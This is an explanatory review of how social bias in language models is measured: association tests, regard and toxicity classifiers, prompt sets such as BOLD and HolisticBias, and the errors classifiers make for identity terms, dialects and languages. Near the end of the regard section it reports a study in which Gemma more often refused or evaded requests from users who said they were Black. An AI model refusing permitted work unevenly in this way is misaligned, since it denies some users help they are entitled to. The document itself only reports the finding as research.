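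The associations in this study came from answers to prompts, so the result doesn't show what the models' vectors contain. The answers also depend on whether the prompt lets a model decline. Four models never inferred status from a surname when they could decline, including GPT-5.4 Mini, which gave elite surnames 41 extra points when it had to answer.

The profiles also contained clear evidence about each applicant, which limits how much a surname could affect the result. A version that kept this evidence but gave no explicit weights for it showed no significant effects after correction for multiple tests. Abdullah X planned repeat runs and an English version but dropped them because spending had passed a preset limit of $6.75.

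### Where associations did predict choices

The strongest evidence for a link comes from Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. They designed two tests for closed models. In the LLM Word Association Test, the model receives a shuffled list of words and writes one of two group labels after each. If a and b are the groups, X_a and X_b are the words stereotypically linked to each, and N(a, X_a) is the number of words from X_a that the model assigns to a, the score is

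bias = N(a, X_a) / [N(a, X_a) + N(a, X_b)] + N(b, X_b) / [N(b, X_a) + N(b, X_b)] − 1

The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no bias. In one example, GPT-4 labelled 14 school subjects "girl" or "boy". Five of the seven subjects it labelled "girl" were in the arts and humanities, and five of the seven it labelled "boy" were in science or mathematics. The score is therefore 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43.

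In the LLM Relative Decision Test, a model chooses between two people. For example, it writes short profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, then recommends which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. Bai and colleagues ran both tests on eight models from 2023 and 2024 and, with each test, found statistically significant bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes. In similar prompts about hiring, GPT-4 tended to recommend the Black candidate for a secretary job and the white candidate for an executive job.

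In one study, GPT-4 did an association task and a decision task in the same prompt. An association score one point higher went with 2.68 times the odds of a stereotypical decision. If the chance of such a decision is 50% at a score of 0, it is about 73% at a score of 1. Embedding scores from OpenAI's text-embedding models also predicted the decisions, but less well. These models were a proxy for GPT-4, whose own embeddings are not public.

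This design makes a link between the associations and the decisions likely. GPT-4's list of associations was already in the text when it made the decision, so it may have kept the decision consistent with the list. The two tasks are also very similar. For example, a model that has just written "Julia" after "wedding" then has to assign Julia or Ben to a wedding workshop. Bai and colleagues acknowledge the similarity and take it as a reason to match bias tests closely to the decisions they are meant to predict.

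The test also requires the model to give each person a different role, with no information about who is better qualified. When Bai and colleagues asked about one person at a time, GPT-4's decisions were less biased. It approved of women studying science 91% of the time and the humanities 100%. The test's design probably explains much of the difference from the Chilean results. An association influences a model most when the model must choose between people with no other information, and much less when it scores an applicant on the evidence.

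Even when a group label affects decisions, the effect may go against the stereotype. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared how thirteen models judged résumés with men's and women's names. Only GPT-3.5-turbo significantly favoured men, by 1.9 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini showed no gap, and the two largest gaps, 5.8 points in Claude 3 Haiku and 2.1 in DeepSeek V3.1, favoured women. All eight models that Bai and colleagues tested, including GPT-3.5-turbo, associated science with boys. Predictions of hiring decisions based on that kind of stereotype would have been right for GPT-3.5-turbo but wrong for Claude 3 Haiku. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* suggests that training models to behave acceptably has shifted their preferences towards women and minority applicants.

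### Short tests and realistic tasks

Tests on a model's output can fail to predict its behaviour too. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) distinguish "trick tests", short artificial prompts designed to elicit bias, from tests based on realistic use. For the trick tests, they asked models questions based on WinoBias and compared the probabilities of male and female words after sentence openings such as "accountant is". For the realistic tests, they had models write a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have a certain job, a profile of an imaginary user with that job, and a short exercise for English learners. They used the pronouns in each text to classify it as about a man or a woman.

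Both kinds of test use three scores. Neutrality is the average absolute difference between the male and female shares across 40 occupations. Skew is the same average with the signs kept, so it shows whether a model favours one gender overall. The stereotype score is the share of results that match an occupation's usual gender minus the share that do not. Suppose a model makes 90% of engineers and 10% of nurses male. Its neutrality and stereotype scores are both 0.8, and its skew is 0. If it instead makes 90% of both male, neutrality stays at 0.8, skew rises to 0.8 and the stereotype score falls to 0.

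Among three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one had the least bias on all the trick tests. If those tests predicted bias in realistic tasks, it would also have the least bias there. Across three scores and three realistic tasks, it had the least bias in two of nine comparisons, while picking a model at random would be right in three on average. Results also differed between the realistic tasks, so a fair result for bedtime stories didn't predict a fair result for user profiles. Results for four Flan-PaLM models were similar.

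Seven models are too few to rule out a modest correlation, and all of them are now old. Lum and colleagues also wrote the realistic prompts themselves rather than taking them from real users. Still, all these tests concerned gender and occupation and used the same list of jobs, so a mismatch in subject is less likely to explain the result than it was for WEAT, and the form of the task itself seems to matter.

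### Associations that don't reach the output

Some newer methods return to the model's internal vectors, but look for whole concepts instead of single words. BiasLens, which Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets*, needs no test questions. To find the vector for "doctor", it trains a classifier to tell the model's activations (its internal values) for sentences about doctors from those for random text. It pushes the activations in the direction that the classifier has learned and records which features of the model change. The bias score is the absolute difference between two cosines:

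S = |cos(doctor, male) − cos(doctor, female)|

Gao and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.94 between association scores and differences in accuracy on a task that classified reviews as positive or negative. They calculated it across six review topics, such as food and service, so it isn't evidence about demographic groups. With six topics, a correlation of 0.94 means that the two rankings differ by one swap of neighbours. On Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation with another fairness measure in the same task was −0.94.

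For gender and occupation, the BiasLens paper compares its method only with SEAT and with a test based on the probabilities the model assigns to certain sentences. The paper also asserts that a patient's insurance status can lead a model to biased diagnoses. It bases this on similarities between concepts such as "surgery" and "private insurance", without examining any diagnoses, so it assumes, rather than tests, that association scores predict how a model treats patients.

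In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) also measured decisions. They averaged a model's activations for statements by experts, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and subtracted the average for statements by beginners to get a vector for expertise. Projecting a prompt's activations onto this vector scores how much expertise the model attributes to the user.

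In three small open models, this score varied when users mentioned their gender, race or income, although these do not indicate expertise. The reading level of the answers varied with income but hardly at all with race or gender. In a separate task, the models judged 111 résumés for an IT job, and hiring rates did not differ significantly between demographic groups. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that tests on outputs understate the associations inside models.

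They also showed that the expertise vector can affect decisions. Adding it to the activations of Gemma 2 2B while the model judged résumés raised the hiring rate from 50% to 75%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 25%. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the representation and the decisions changed as a result. But the change was artificial, and the ordinary differences between groups left hiring rates about the same. In Llama 3 8B, rejected applicants often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, even though subtracting the vector cut hiring from 95% to 41%. So even if a large artificial change to a vector alters decisions, the vector may not explain the decisions the model normally makes.

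The evidence for differences by gender and race is also unclear. The text describes several, but none were significant according to the main chart's caption. Some go against the usual stereotypes, since Gemma 2 9B gave high expertise scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users.

Like the Chilean study, this one found an association with little effect on decisions. Abdullah X warns against treating an association as proof of discrimination. Fuentes and Mueller warn that a model can pass a test on its outputs and still contain associations that might affect its outputs under other conditions, such as after further training. Both warnings are reasonable, but Fuentes and Mueller did not test the risk they describe.

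### When the embedding makes the decision

When recruitment software ranks résumés by cosine similarity, the embedding can determine the outcome directly, because no separate model processes the vectors before the ranking. As Yadav points out, any demographic association in the vectors then enters every ranking before the software applies other rules.

A WEAT score still doesn't give the size of the effect. WEAT compares lists of single words, while the ranking compares whole documents in which a name is a small part. The effect on the ranking depends on how far the name moves a résumé's cosine similarity relative to the gaps between applicants. Suppose two résumés have similarities of 0.81 and 0.80 with an advertisement. If a different name lowered the first by 0.02, that applicant would lose the top place. If the second résumé had a similarity of 0.70, the same shift would not change the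 order. WEAT's d can't distinguish these cases because it measures separation, not the size of the shift.

*Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) measured how much names can reorder candidates in search models that keep a vector for each word piece instead of one per document. The researchers gave every candidate in a pool the same name, then replaced it for all of them with a name associated with another race. The top candidate changed in 17% of pools of 10 and in 45.5% of pools of 50. The shared name should be irrelevant to the ranking, but these results show that changing it can reorder candidates with similar scores, and larger pools probably contain more of these. Because all the candidates in a pool shared a name, the results don't show an advantage for one group.

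Grammar can have a similar effect. *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) tested how masculine and feminine word forms affect rankings of candidates. The rankings were less stable in French, Spanish and German than in English and Dutch, which mark gender less. The shifts favoured men in some embedding models and women in others. In English, some models had extreme scores for the direction of bias even though candidates moved by less than one place on average, so a consistent direction did not mean a large effect.

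To find out whether a system favours a group, an auditor has to change one applicant's group signal while keeping the competitors the same. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes a method that creates versions of a résumé with different signals of gender, age, place of residence, language or disability, then uses the same steps to compute a cosine score for each. An auditor can then count how often the change moves an applicant onto or off the shortlist.

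### When a score is evidence about treatment

An association score is good evidence about treatment when the decision uses nearly the same comparison as the test. If changing only the name on a résumé shifts its cosine similarity, that shift is direct evidence about a program that ranks résumés by cosine similarity. A WEAT built from the jobs and pronouns in WinoBias is useful evidence about coreference, at least when comparing versions of one embedding. Associations found by prompting a model are a reasonable warning about how it may act when it must assign people to roles and knows little else about them.

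The evidence that association scores predict treatment is much weaker when the model sees detailed qualifications, when the test and the decision involve different words or groups, or when someone uses the score to choose between models. In those cases, a high score is a reason to test the model's decisions, but it gives little idea of the size or even the direction of any unfairness. It also doesn't show that weakening the association would make decisions fairer. Decisions may still be unfair when the score is low, because the word lists may have missed the association that matters.

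Testing a shortlisting program directly is often not much harder than measuring its associations. An auditor can submit the same applications under different names and compare which ones get through, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did with employers. This can be cheap even for closed models. In the Chilean study, the accepted answers on both associations and decisions cost about three dollars in total.

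## How does a classifier turn a model's text into a bias score?

Researchers use a classifier to compare the texts themselves when a model's writing doesn't lead to a decision an auditor could count, such as who makes a shortlist. Much of what a language model writes, such as biographies and stories, leads to no such decision but can still portray one group worse than another.

### From prompts to a gap

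The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Write prompts that are identical except for the group they name, such as "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as".
2. Have the model continue each prompt many times.
3. Replace the group's name in each text with a placeholder such as "XYZ", so that the classifier can't react to the name itself.
4. Score or label every text with the classifier.
5. Average the results for each group, subtract one average from the other and calculate the uncertainty of the difference.

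If p_A and p_B are the shares of texts about groups A and B that the classifier labels negative, and n_A and n_B are the numbers of texts, the gap and its 95% confidence interval are

Δ = p_A − p_B

Δ ± 1.96 √[ p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B ]

Suppose the classifier labels 150 of 500 texts about women and 120 of 500 texts about men as negative. The gap is 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 to 11.5 points. This interval barely excludes zero, and it is wide enough to include both trivial and large gaps.

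Detecting a gap of two points takes far more text. With shares near 25%, the interval narrows to two points either side only at about 3,600 texts per group. At that size, a study would still miss a true gap of two points about half the time, because the measured gap is as likely to fall below two as above it. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap, the study needs about 7,400 texts per group. Rare labels need fewer texts, and about 770 per group are enough to detect a difference between 3% and 1%.

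These figures hold only if the texts are independent. But continuations of the same prompt resemble each other, and the gap may vary from prompt to prompt. Another thousand continuations of "The woman worked as" would make the result for that prompt more precise but reveal little about other prompts. Researchers can allow for this by using more prompts and by resampling whole prompts, rather than single texts, when they calculate the interval.

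### Sentiment, toxicity and regard

The classifier in step 4 usually measures sentiment, toxicity or regard. Sentiment is how positive or negative the language is overall. Many bias studies measure it with VADER, a program that looks up each word's rating in a list, adjusts for context with a few rules and gives the text a score from −1 to 1. Toxicity is how likely people are to see a text as rude, hateful or abusive. Regard is how favourably the text portrays a particular group.

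*The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019) introduced regard because sentiment scores missed some obvious insults. Two popular sentiment tools rated "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral. The table shows four of the paper's example sentences with its labels for sentiment and regard. The toxicity labels in the last column are based on the definition of toxicity, not a classifier's output.

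| Sentence | Sentiment | Regard for XYZ | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy. | Positive | Negative | Low |
| XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone. | Negative | Positive | Low |
| XYZ was very bright and was always helpful. | Positive | Positive | Low |
| XYZ was a major bully. | Negative | Negative | Perhaps high |

The second sentence is sad but flattering. A model that wrote more often about the deaths of kind men than of kind women would have a sentiment gap without portraying men any worse. Under Sheng and colleagues' annotation rules, even "XYZ was murdered by a neighbor" has no effect on regard, because the murder isn't a characteristic of the victim. Being laid off usually doesn't lower regard either, although being fired does.

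Toxicity scores miss polite disparagement. If a model made every man a doctor and every woman a waitress, its texts would contain no abuse and would probably differ little in sentiment. They would differ in regard, because the annotation rules count "doctor" as positive and "waitress" as neutral. But the regard score adopts society's ranking of jobs, including the parts that some people would call prejudiced, because annotators had to judge how most people would see XYZ.

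### A classifier trained on 212 sentences

Sheng and colleagues wrote ten sentence openings, five about occupations ("XYZ had a part-time job as") and five about respect ("XYZ was described as"). They replaced XYZ with each of six groups (women, men, Black, white, gay and straight people) and had language models continue the sentences. They chose 360 of the resulting sentences, and three annotators labelled each for sentiment and regard. At least two annotators agreed on positive, neutral or negative regard for 302 of them.

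The researchers used 212 of these sentences to train a BERT model, 60 to tune it and 30 to test it. The model was about 78% accurate for respect and 79% for occupations, and it beat the other models they tried by more than 20 points on the test sentences. With only 30 test sentences, though, one more error would lower accuracy by over three points, and the confidence interval for an accuracy of 79% is roughly 60% to 90%.

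They also calculated how closely sentiment tracks regard. The table gives rank correlations.

| Comparison | Respect | Occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Human sentiment labels and human regard labels | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| VADER and human sentiment labels | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| VADER and human regard labels | 0.69 | 0.54 |

For occupations, VADER's correlation with regard was only 0.54. A better sentiment tool would fix only part of this, since even people's own sentiment labels correlated with regard at 0.70. Descriptions of respect tend to use adjectives that reveal the attitude, while sentences about jobs are worded neutrally and leave the reader to infer the job's status. The 0.54 may also be too high for ordinary output, because Sheng and colleagues chose equal numbers of sentences that VADER had scored as positive and negative for annotation, which would exclude sentences like the one about the pimp.

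They then scored 500 GPT-2 texts for each group in each context. In the occupation texts, GPT-2 portrayed Black people, women and gay people more negatively than white people, men and straight people. In the respect texts, men fared worse than women. The word "prostitute" appeared frequently in the occupation texts, which may account for much of the difference. Averaging the two contexts could have hidden the gender gap. The regard classifier also found larger gaps in negative texts than VADER did, so relying on sentiment would have underestimated them.

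Later versions used more data. The code repository *nlg-bias* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019) contains two sets of three BERT models. The models in each set vote on the label, with an accuracy of 77% for the first set and 80% for the second, which also includes an "other" label. In December 2020 the researchers added a single BERT model trained on 1,700 sentences, which was 84% accurate on a new test set and 87% on the old one. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and software, offers a regard tool that needs only a few lines of code to take two lists of sentences and return the difference between their scores.

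All of these classifiers learned mainly from short sentences with similar openings. Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, considered the original classifier unsuitable for ordinary web text. For each of 97 group terms, they had a large language model, Mixtral, label up to 50,000 web sentences that mention the term. They then trained a smaller model, RoBERTa, to reproduce the labels. It reached an F1 of 0.91, or 0.82 when every category counts equally. But they also used two versions of Mixtral to check the test labels, so these scores mostly measure agreement with Mixtral rather than with people.

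### Where the prompts come from

Ten prompt openings cover very little of what people ask a model to write. Three larger prompt sets have become standard, and they differ in how well they isolate the effect of the demographic group.

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) scored sentences from web pages linked on Reddit with Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. It took 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the classifier's scale so that toxic ones would be well represented, then cut each of the 100,000 sentences in half and used the first half as the prompt. The prompts don't come in versions for different groups, so they measure only how readily a model produces toxic text. A researcher who wants to measure bias has to add the groups.

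For *BOLD*, Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021) took 23,679 prompts from English Wikipedia, covering 43 groups defined by profession, gender, race, religion or political ideology. Each prompt is the first six to nine words of a real sentence, such as "Anthony Tyler Quinn is an American actor who". For gender, they used only actors so that differences between men's and women's jobs wouldn't affect the comparison. The prompts are still about different people with different careers, so a gap between groups' scores can come from the people rather than the model. Dhamala and colleagues therefore also scored Wikipedia's own sentences and found that most of the models they tested, including GPT-2, had larger gaps than Wikipedia.

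Some of BOLD's groups are small. Its seven religious and spiritual beliefs have 639 prompts in total, or about 91 each. With one continuation per prompt and shares near 25%, the gap between two of these groups would be uncertain by about 13 points either way.

*I'm sorry to hear that* (Smith, Hall and colleagues, 2022) returned to templates, but with far more groups. Its dataset, HolisticBias, combines nearly 600 descriptors on 13 demographic axes with sentence templates to produce over 450,000 prompts. Experts and people with lived experience of the terms helped compile it. Because a researcher can change the descriptor and keep the rest of the sentence, HolisticBias comes closer than BOLD to prompts that differ only in the group, but its text is less natural.

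### Averages, thresholds and worst cases

The same scores can give opposite results depending on how a researcher combines them. Suppose a model writes ten texts about each of two groups. All ten texts about group A have a toxicity score of 0.45. Nine of the texts about group B score 0.05 and one scores 0.95. Group A has the higher average, 0.45 against 0.14. But group B has more texts above 0.5, one in ten against none, and the highest single score.

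*PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) reports all three kinds of result. If t(p, i) is the toxicity score of the i-th continuation of prompt p, they are

average toxicity = mean over p of [ mean over i of t(p, i) ]

expected maximum toxicity = mean over p of [ max over i of t(p, i) ]

toxicity probability = share of prompts p for which max over i of t(p, i) ≥ 0.5

The average describes a model's typical behaviour, while the other two describe its worst behaviour, which matters if one abusive text in a thousand can do harm. But the other two also depend on how many texts the researcher samples. Gehman and colleagues sampled 25 continuations per prompt and found that GPT-2 wrote at least one toxic text for 48% of the non-toxic prompts. If all these prompts carried the same risk, a toxicity rate of 2.6% per text would produce that figure, and sampling ten continuations instead of 25 would lower it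 to 23%.

Worst-case measures also magnify differences between groups. If 1% of the texts about one group and 2% of those about another are toxic, the gap is one percentage point. The chance of at least one toxic text in 25 is 22% for the first group and 40% for the second, a gap of 18 points. Both gaps are correct, but a reader needs to know the number of samples to interpret the larger one.

The threshold is a convention. Dhamala and colleagues set VADER's thresholds at 0.5 and −0.5 after looking at texts whose sentiment they knew, and counted a text as toxic if their classifier assigned it any of six labels, such as "insult" or "threat". Later studies have mostly kept these rules.

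### The same classifiers on newer models

Researchers still apply these tools to recent models. Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026), in *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, tested VaultGemma, a model trained with a method that limits the influence of any single training example. They compared it with two ordinary Gemma models, using Sheng and colleagues' regard classifier, VADER and a toxicity classifier called Detoxify. For regard and sentiment, they calculated the gap in each of the three labels and averaged the sizes:

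mean absolute gap = ( |Δ_positive| + |Δ_neutral| + |Δ_negative| ) / 3

The table gives the gender gaps in percentage points. On BOLD, for example, the classifier rated the regard in Gemma-3-1B's text about men as positive 8.05 points less often than in its text about women, neutral 6.40 points more often and negative 1.64 points more often. The absolute values of these gaps average 5.36 points.

| Model | Regard, BOLD | Regard, HolisticBias | Sentiment, BOLD | Sentiment, HolisticBias |
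|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma-1B | 0.75 | 2.35 | 2.60 | 2.15 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.98 | 1.96 | 2.25 | 0.42 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 5.36 | 0.90 | 6.46 | 0.40 |

With the same classifier, changing the prompts completely reversed the ranking on regard. Gemma-3-1B had the largest gap on BOLD and the smallest on HolisticBias. Some of the differences are probably noise. Each prompt set supplied 6,020 texts for four groups, or about 1,500 per group. Because absolute values can't cancel out, noise alone would give an unbiased model a mean absolute gap of roughly one point. The 5.36 gap is too large to be noise, but it may partly reflect which actors and actresses BOLD includes.

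On BOLD, no group's toxicity rate exceeded 0.5%. On HolisticBias, 5.3% of Gemma-3-1B's texts about Black people were toxic, compared with 3.2% of its texts about white people. With 1,500 texts per group, the 95% confidence interval for that gap is about 0.7 to 3.5 percentage points.

Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, also used BOLD but had models produce toxic content about each group, and the rates were far higher. Llama 3.1 8B scored above the threshold in 88.9% of its texts and Qwen2.5 14B in 56.5%. Quantization shrinks a model by storing its numbers less precisely. Storing Qwen's weights in three bits cut its toxicity rate to 19.4%, but the differences between groups generally stayed much the same, so lower toxicity is not evidence of lower bias. It may not even mean better behaviour, since strong quantization also made the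 models worse at following instructions.

A threshold can also make a small effect look large. *AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025) asked 21 models 234 ordinary questions, such as how parents can support children's education at home, and versions of each that mentioned a disability. It counted how often the answer to the disability version scored at least 5% worse. Depending on the model, this happened in 47% to 61% of pairs on regard and 50% to 62% on VADER. But if mentioning a disability made no difference and scores varied at random, nearly half of the pairs would still score at least 5% worse. The share that scored at least 5% better would have been a useful comparison. A test of the average scores did find significant differences for Llama 3.1 8B and visual impairments, so there may be a real effect that is much smaller than the percentages suggest. Regard is also a doubtful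 measure here, because the original classifier was trained on sentences about gender, race and sexual orientation. Dhamala and colleagues had used it only for gender and two racial groups for that reason.

Some prompts call for a negative answer. A truthful sentence about a politician's corruption conviction will score badly whoever the politician is. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, therefore subtract the score of a reference text:

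relative negative regard = negative regard of the model's text − negative regard of the Wikipedia text

If the classifier gives the Wikipedia sentence 0.80 and the model's sentence 0.70, the result is −0.10. A negative value means the model's sentence was gentler than Wikipedia's, which isn't always good. For example, some answers about Jesse Jackson Jr. mentioned only "legal trouble", while others reported his corruption conviction.

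Haq and Saldías used the measure to compare users rather than the people described. They gave Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B 2,219 BOLD prompts, each with six user profiles. Some users stated that they were Black, Singaporean or white, and others wrote the instruction in African American English, Singapore English or standard English. Relative negative regard was 0.005 lower for users who said they were Black, and 0.008 lower for users who said they were Singaporean, than for users who said they were white. It was 0.006 higher for African American English and 0.016 higher for Singapore English than for standard English. Haq and Saldías conclude that safety training reacts to explicit labels and not to dialect.

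These effects are tiny on a scale from 0 to 1. The study also used only one wording for each dialect, so it can't separate the effect of the dialect from the effect of the wording. Subtracting the reference scores matters little here, because every profile received the same prompts and the reference scores largely cancel out. It matters more for comparisons between topics, where some Wikipedia texts are much more negative than others.

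The study also found that Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse or evade the request when the user said he was Black than when he said he was white, usually by asking for the full prompt instead of completing it. A regard classifier can't detect this difference because these responses contain no answer to score, so Haq and Saldías left them out of the regard analysis.

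## What errors do text classifiers add to the measurement?

A gap between two groups' toxicity scores can come from the model that wrote the texts or from the classifier that scored them. Every classifier flags some harmless texts (false positives) and misses some toxic ones (false negatives). If it makes these errors at the same rates for both groups, they shrink a real gap but can't create one. If the rates differ, the errors can create a gap, hide one or reverse it.

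### How unequal errors create a gap

Let π be the true share of toxic texts about a group. The true-positive rate, TPR, is the share of toxic texts that the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of harmless texts that it flags. The share of all texts that it flags is then

q = TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π)

Suppose 5% of a model's texts about each of two groups are toxic, and the classifier catches 80% of these in both groups. It also flags 2% of the harmless texts about group A and 6% of those about group B. This gives

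q_A = 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.059

q_B = 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.06 × 0.95 = 0.097

A study would report toxicity rates of 5.9% and 9.7%, even though the model treats the groups alike. Collecting more text would only narrow the confidence interval around this false gap of 3.8 percentage points.

A small difference in false-positive rates matters this much because harmless texts outnumber toxic ones by 19 to 1. In group B, 59% of the flagged texts are harmless. This share rises as models become less toxic. If only 0.1% of a model's texts are toxic and the classifier flags 0.5% of the harmless ones, about six in seven flags are wrong.

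Solving the equation for π gives a correction:

π = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The corrected rate is (0.059 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 0.05 for group A and (0.097 − 0.06) / (0.80 − 0.06) = 0.05 for group B. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The correction requires both error rates for each group separately. If a researcher used the average false-positive rate of 4% for both groups, the formula would give 2.5% and 7.5%, a wider false gap than the original. The error rates also have to come from similar texts, scored by the same version of the classifier at the same threshold. Rates measured on Wikipedia comments may not hold for biographies written by a language model, so people usually have to label a new sample.

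Estimating a classifier's error rates for each group takes a lot of labelling. If a researcher estimated group B's false-positive rate as 5% instead of 6%, the group's corrected toxicity rate would rise from 5% to 6.3%. Estimating a rate of 6% to within one percentage point requires about 2,200 harmless texts about that group. The true-positive rate is harder to estimate, since finding 100 toxic texts would mean reading about 2,000, but errors in it matter less here. Using 70% instead of 80% would raise group B's corrected rate only to 5.8%.

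### Identity terms

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes how such unequal errors arise. The researchers, who worked at Jigsaw, the Google unit behind the toxicity classifier Perspective API, trained a neural network on 127,820 labelled comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If about a tenth of the training comments were toxic, as in the researchers' test set, more than half of those containing "gay" were toxic. The network had too few harmless examples to learn that the word itself was not an insult.

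To measure the problem, Dixon and colleagues inserted 51 identity terms into toxic and harmless templates, such as "I hate all ___" and "I am ___". They compared the false-positive rate for each term t with the overall rate and added up the differences:

false positive equality difference = Σ_t |FPR − FPR_t|

The researchers then added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected terms to the training data. This lowered the sum of the gaps between each term's false-positive rate and the overall rate from 74.1 to 52.9. Adding the same number of random passages didn't lower it. With 51 terms, the sum can't exceed 51 for one network, so these figures probably cover all ten networks trained on each version of the data. If so, the average gap was about 15 percentage points before the change and 10 to 11 afterwards.

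The networks performed almost as well on ordinary comments after the change. The chance that a network scored a random toxic comment above a random harmless one was 96.0% before the change and 95.9% afterwards. A classifier can therefore do well on a general test and still make very different errors for different groups.

Replacing the group's name with "XYZ" before scoring, as Sheng and colleagues did, prevents the name from affecting the classifier's score, but other words that reveal the group, such as "mosque" or "wheelchair", can still affect it.

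### Dialect and language

A classifier's output can also depend on how a text is written. For *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on two widely used sets of labelled tweets. They inferred each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary and compared African American English with what they call white-aligned English. The table shows how often the classifiers wrongly applied a label to tweets that annotators had not given that label.

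| Training data | Wrong label | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 25,000 tweets | Hate speech | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| 100,000 tweets | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| 100,000 tweets | Hateful | 1.7% | 0.8% |

The first classifier was nevertheless more accurate overall on African American English (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%). This is probably because annotators had labelled most of the African American English tweets in that dataset as offensive, so a classifier that overused the label was usually right. Comparing accuracy between groups would therefore have suggested a bias against white-aligned English.

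These error rates are calculated as if the annotators' labels were correct. Sap and colleagues tested that assumption by asking new workers to rate 1,351 tweets. Without further information, the workers said that 42.5% of the African American English tweets could offend someone. When the researchers pointed out the likely dialect, the figure fell to 33.1%. The correction formula can therefore recover only the rate that a particular set of labellers would report. If the original labels exaggerated how offensive the dialect is, the true false-positive rate is probably higher than 46.3%.

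The toxicity classifier Perspective had the same problem. It scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% toxicity and the African American English equivalent, "I saw his ass yesterday", at 95%. If a language model answers users in their own dialect, a toxicity classifier may score its answers to Black users as more toxic even when the content is the same.

Classifiers can also score text in one language higher than equivalent text in another. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) machine-translated 10,000 German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions with Perspective. The German versions scored higher by a median of 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a threshold of 0.7, a moderator would have removed about ten times as many tweets in German as in English. Softening of insults in translation seems unlikely to explain the gap, because Italian tweets translated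 with the same program scored almost the same in English as in Italian. German summaries of Wikipedia articles also scored higher than English ones.

Nogara and colleagues couldn't find the cause of the bias, but a few exact values made up more than 10% of all scores for tweets from German-speaking countries, which suggests a fault in the classifier. They also found that the gap between a tweet's German and English scores correlated at 0.9 with its German score, and concluded that the bias is worst for the most toxic tweets. Part of that correlation is automatic, because the gap is the German score minus the English one. The scores for the translated tweets date from late 2023, and later updates to the classifier may have changed them.

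The error went the other way in Hindi. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) cites a test in which Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. A ranking of languages by the toxicity of a model's output therefore partly reflects the classifier's errors.

### Polite stereotypes and conflicting scores

The correction formula can't help with polite stereotypes, such as a model describing every man as a doctor and every woman as a waitress, because a low toxicity score for such texts is correct under the classifier's definition of toxicity.

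Classifiers also miss some hostility. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically missed implicit hate speech, which readers need background knowledge to recognize. Nogara and colleagues describe earlier research in which well-known antisemitic code words substantially lowered a message's score. If hostility towards one group is more often implicit, the classifier catches a smaller share of it. Suppose 5% of texts about group A and 10% of texts about group B are hostile. The classifier catches 80% of the hostile texts about A but only 40% of those about B, and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless texts about each group. It then flags 5.9% of the texts about A and 5.8% of those about B, so the two rates look almost equal even though texts about B are hostile twice as often.

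Classifiers can also disagree about the same sentences. In *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored the texts in several bias benchmarks for toxicity, sentiment and regard. In one comparison, stereotypical sentences scored higher on toxicity and lower on sentiment than the others, but about the same on regard. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that some scores reflect style rather than fairness.

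The regard score could equally be the wrong one. Many stereotypes are unflattering and should lower regard, and the regard classifiers were trained mostly on short sentences with similar openings. All three scores could also be right if flattering stereotypes offset unflattering ones in the regard score while the unflattering ones used harsher words. To find out which explanation is correct, people would have to rate how a sample of the sentences portrays each group.

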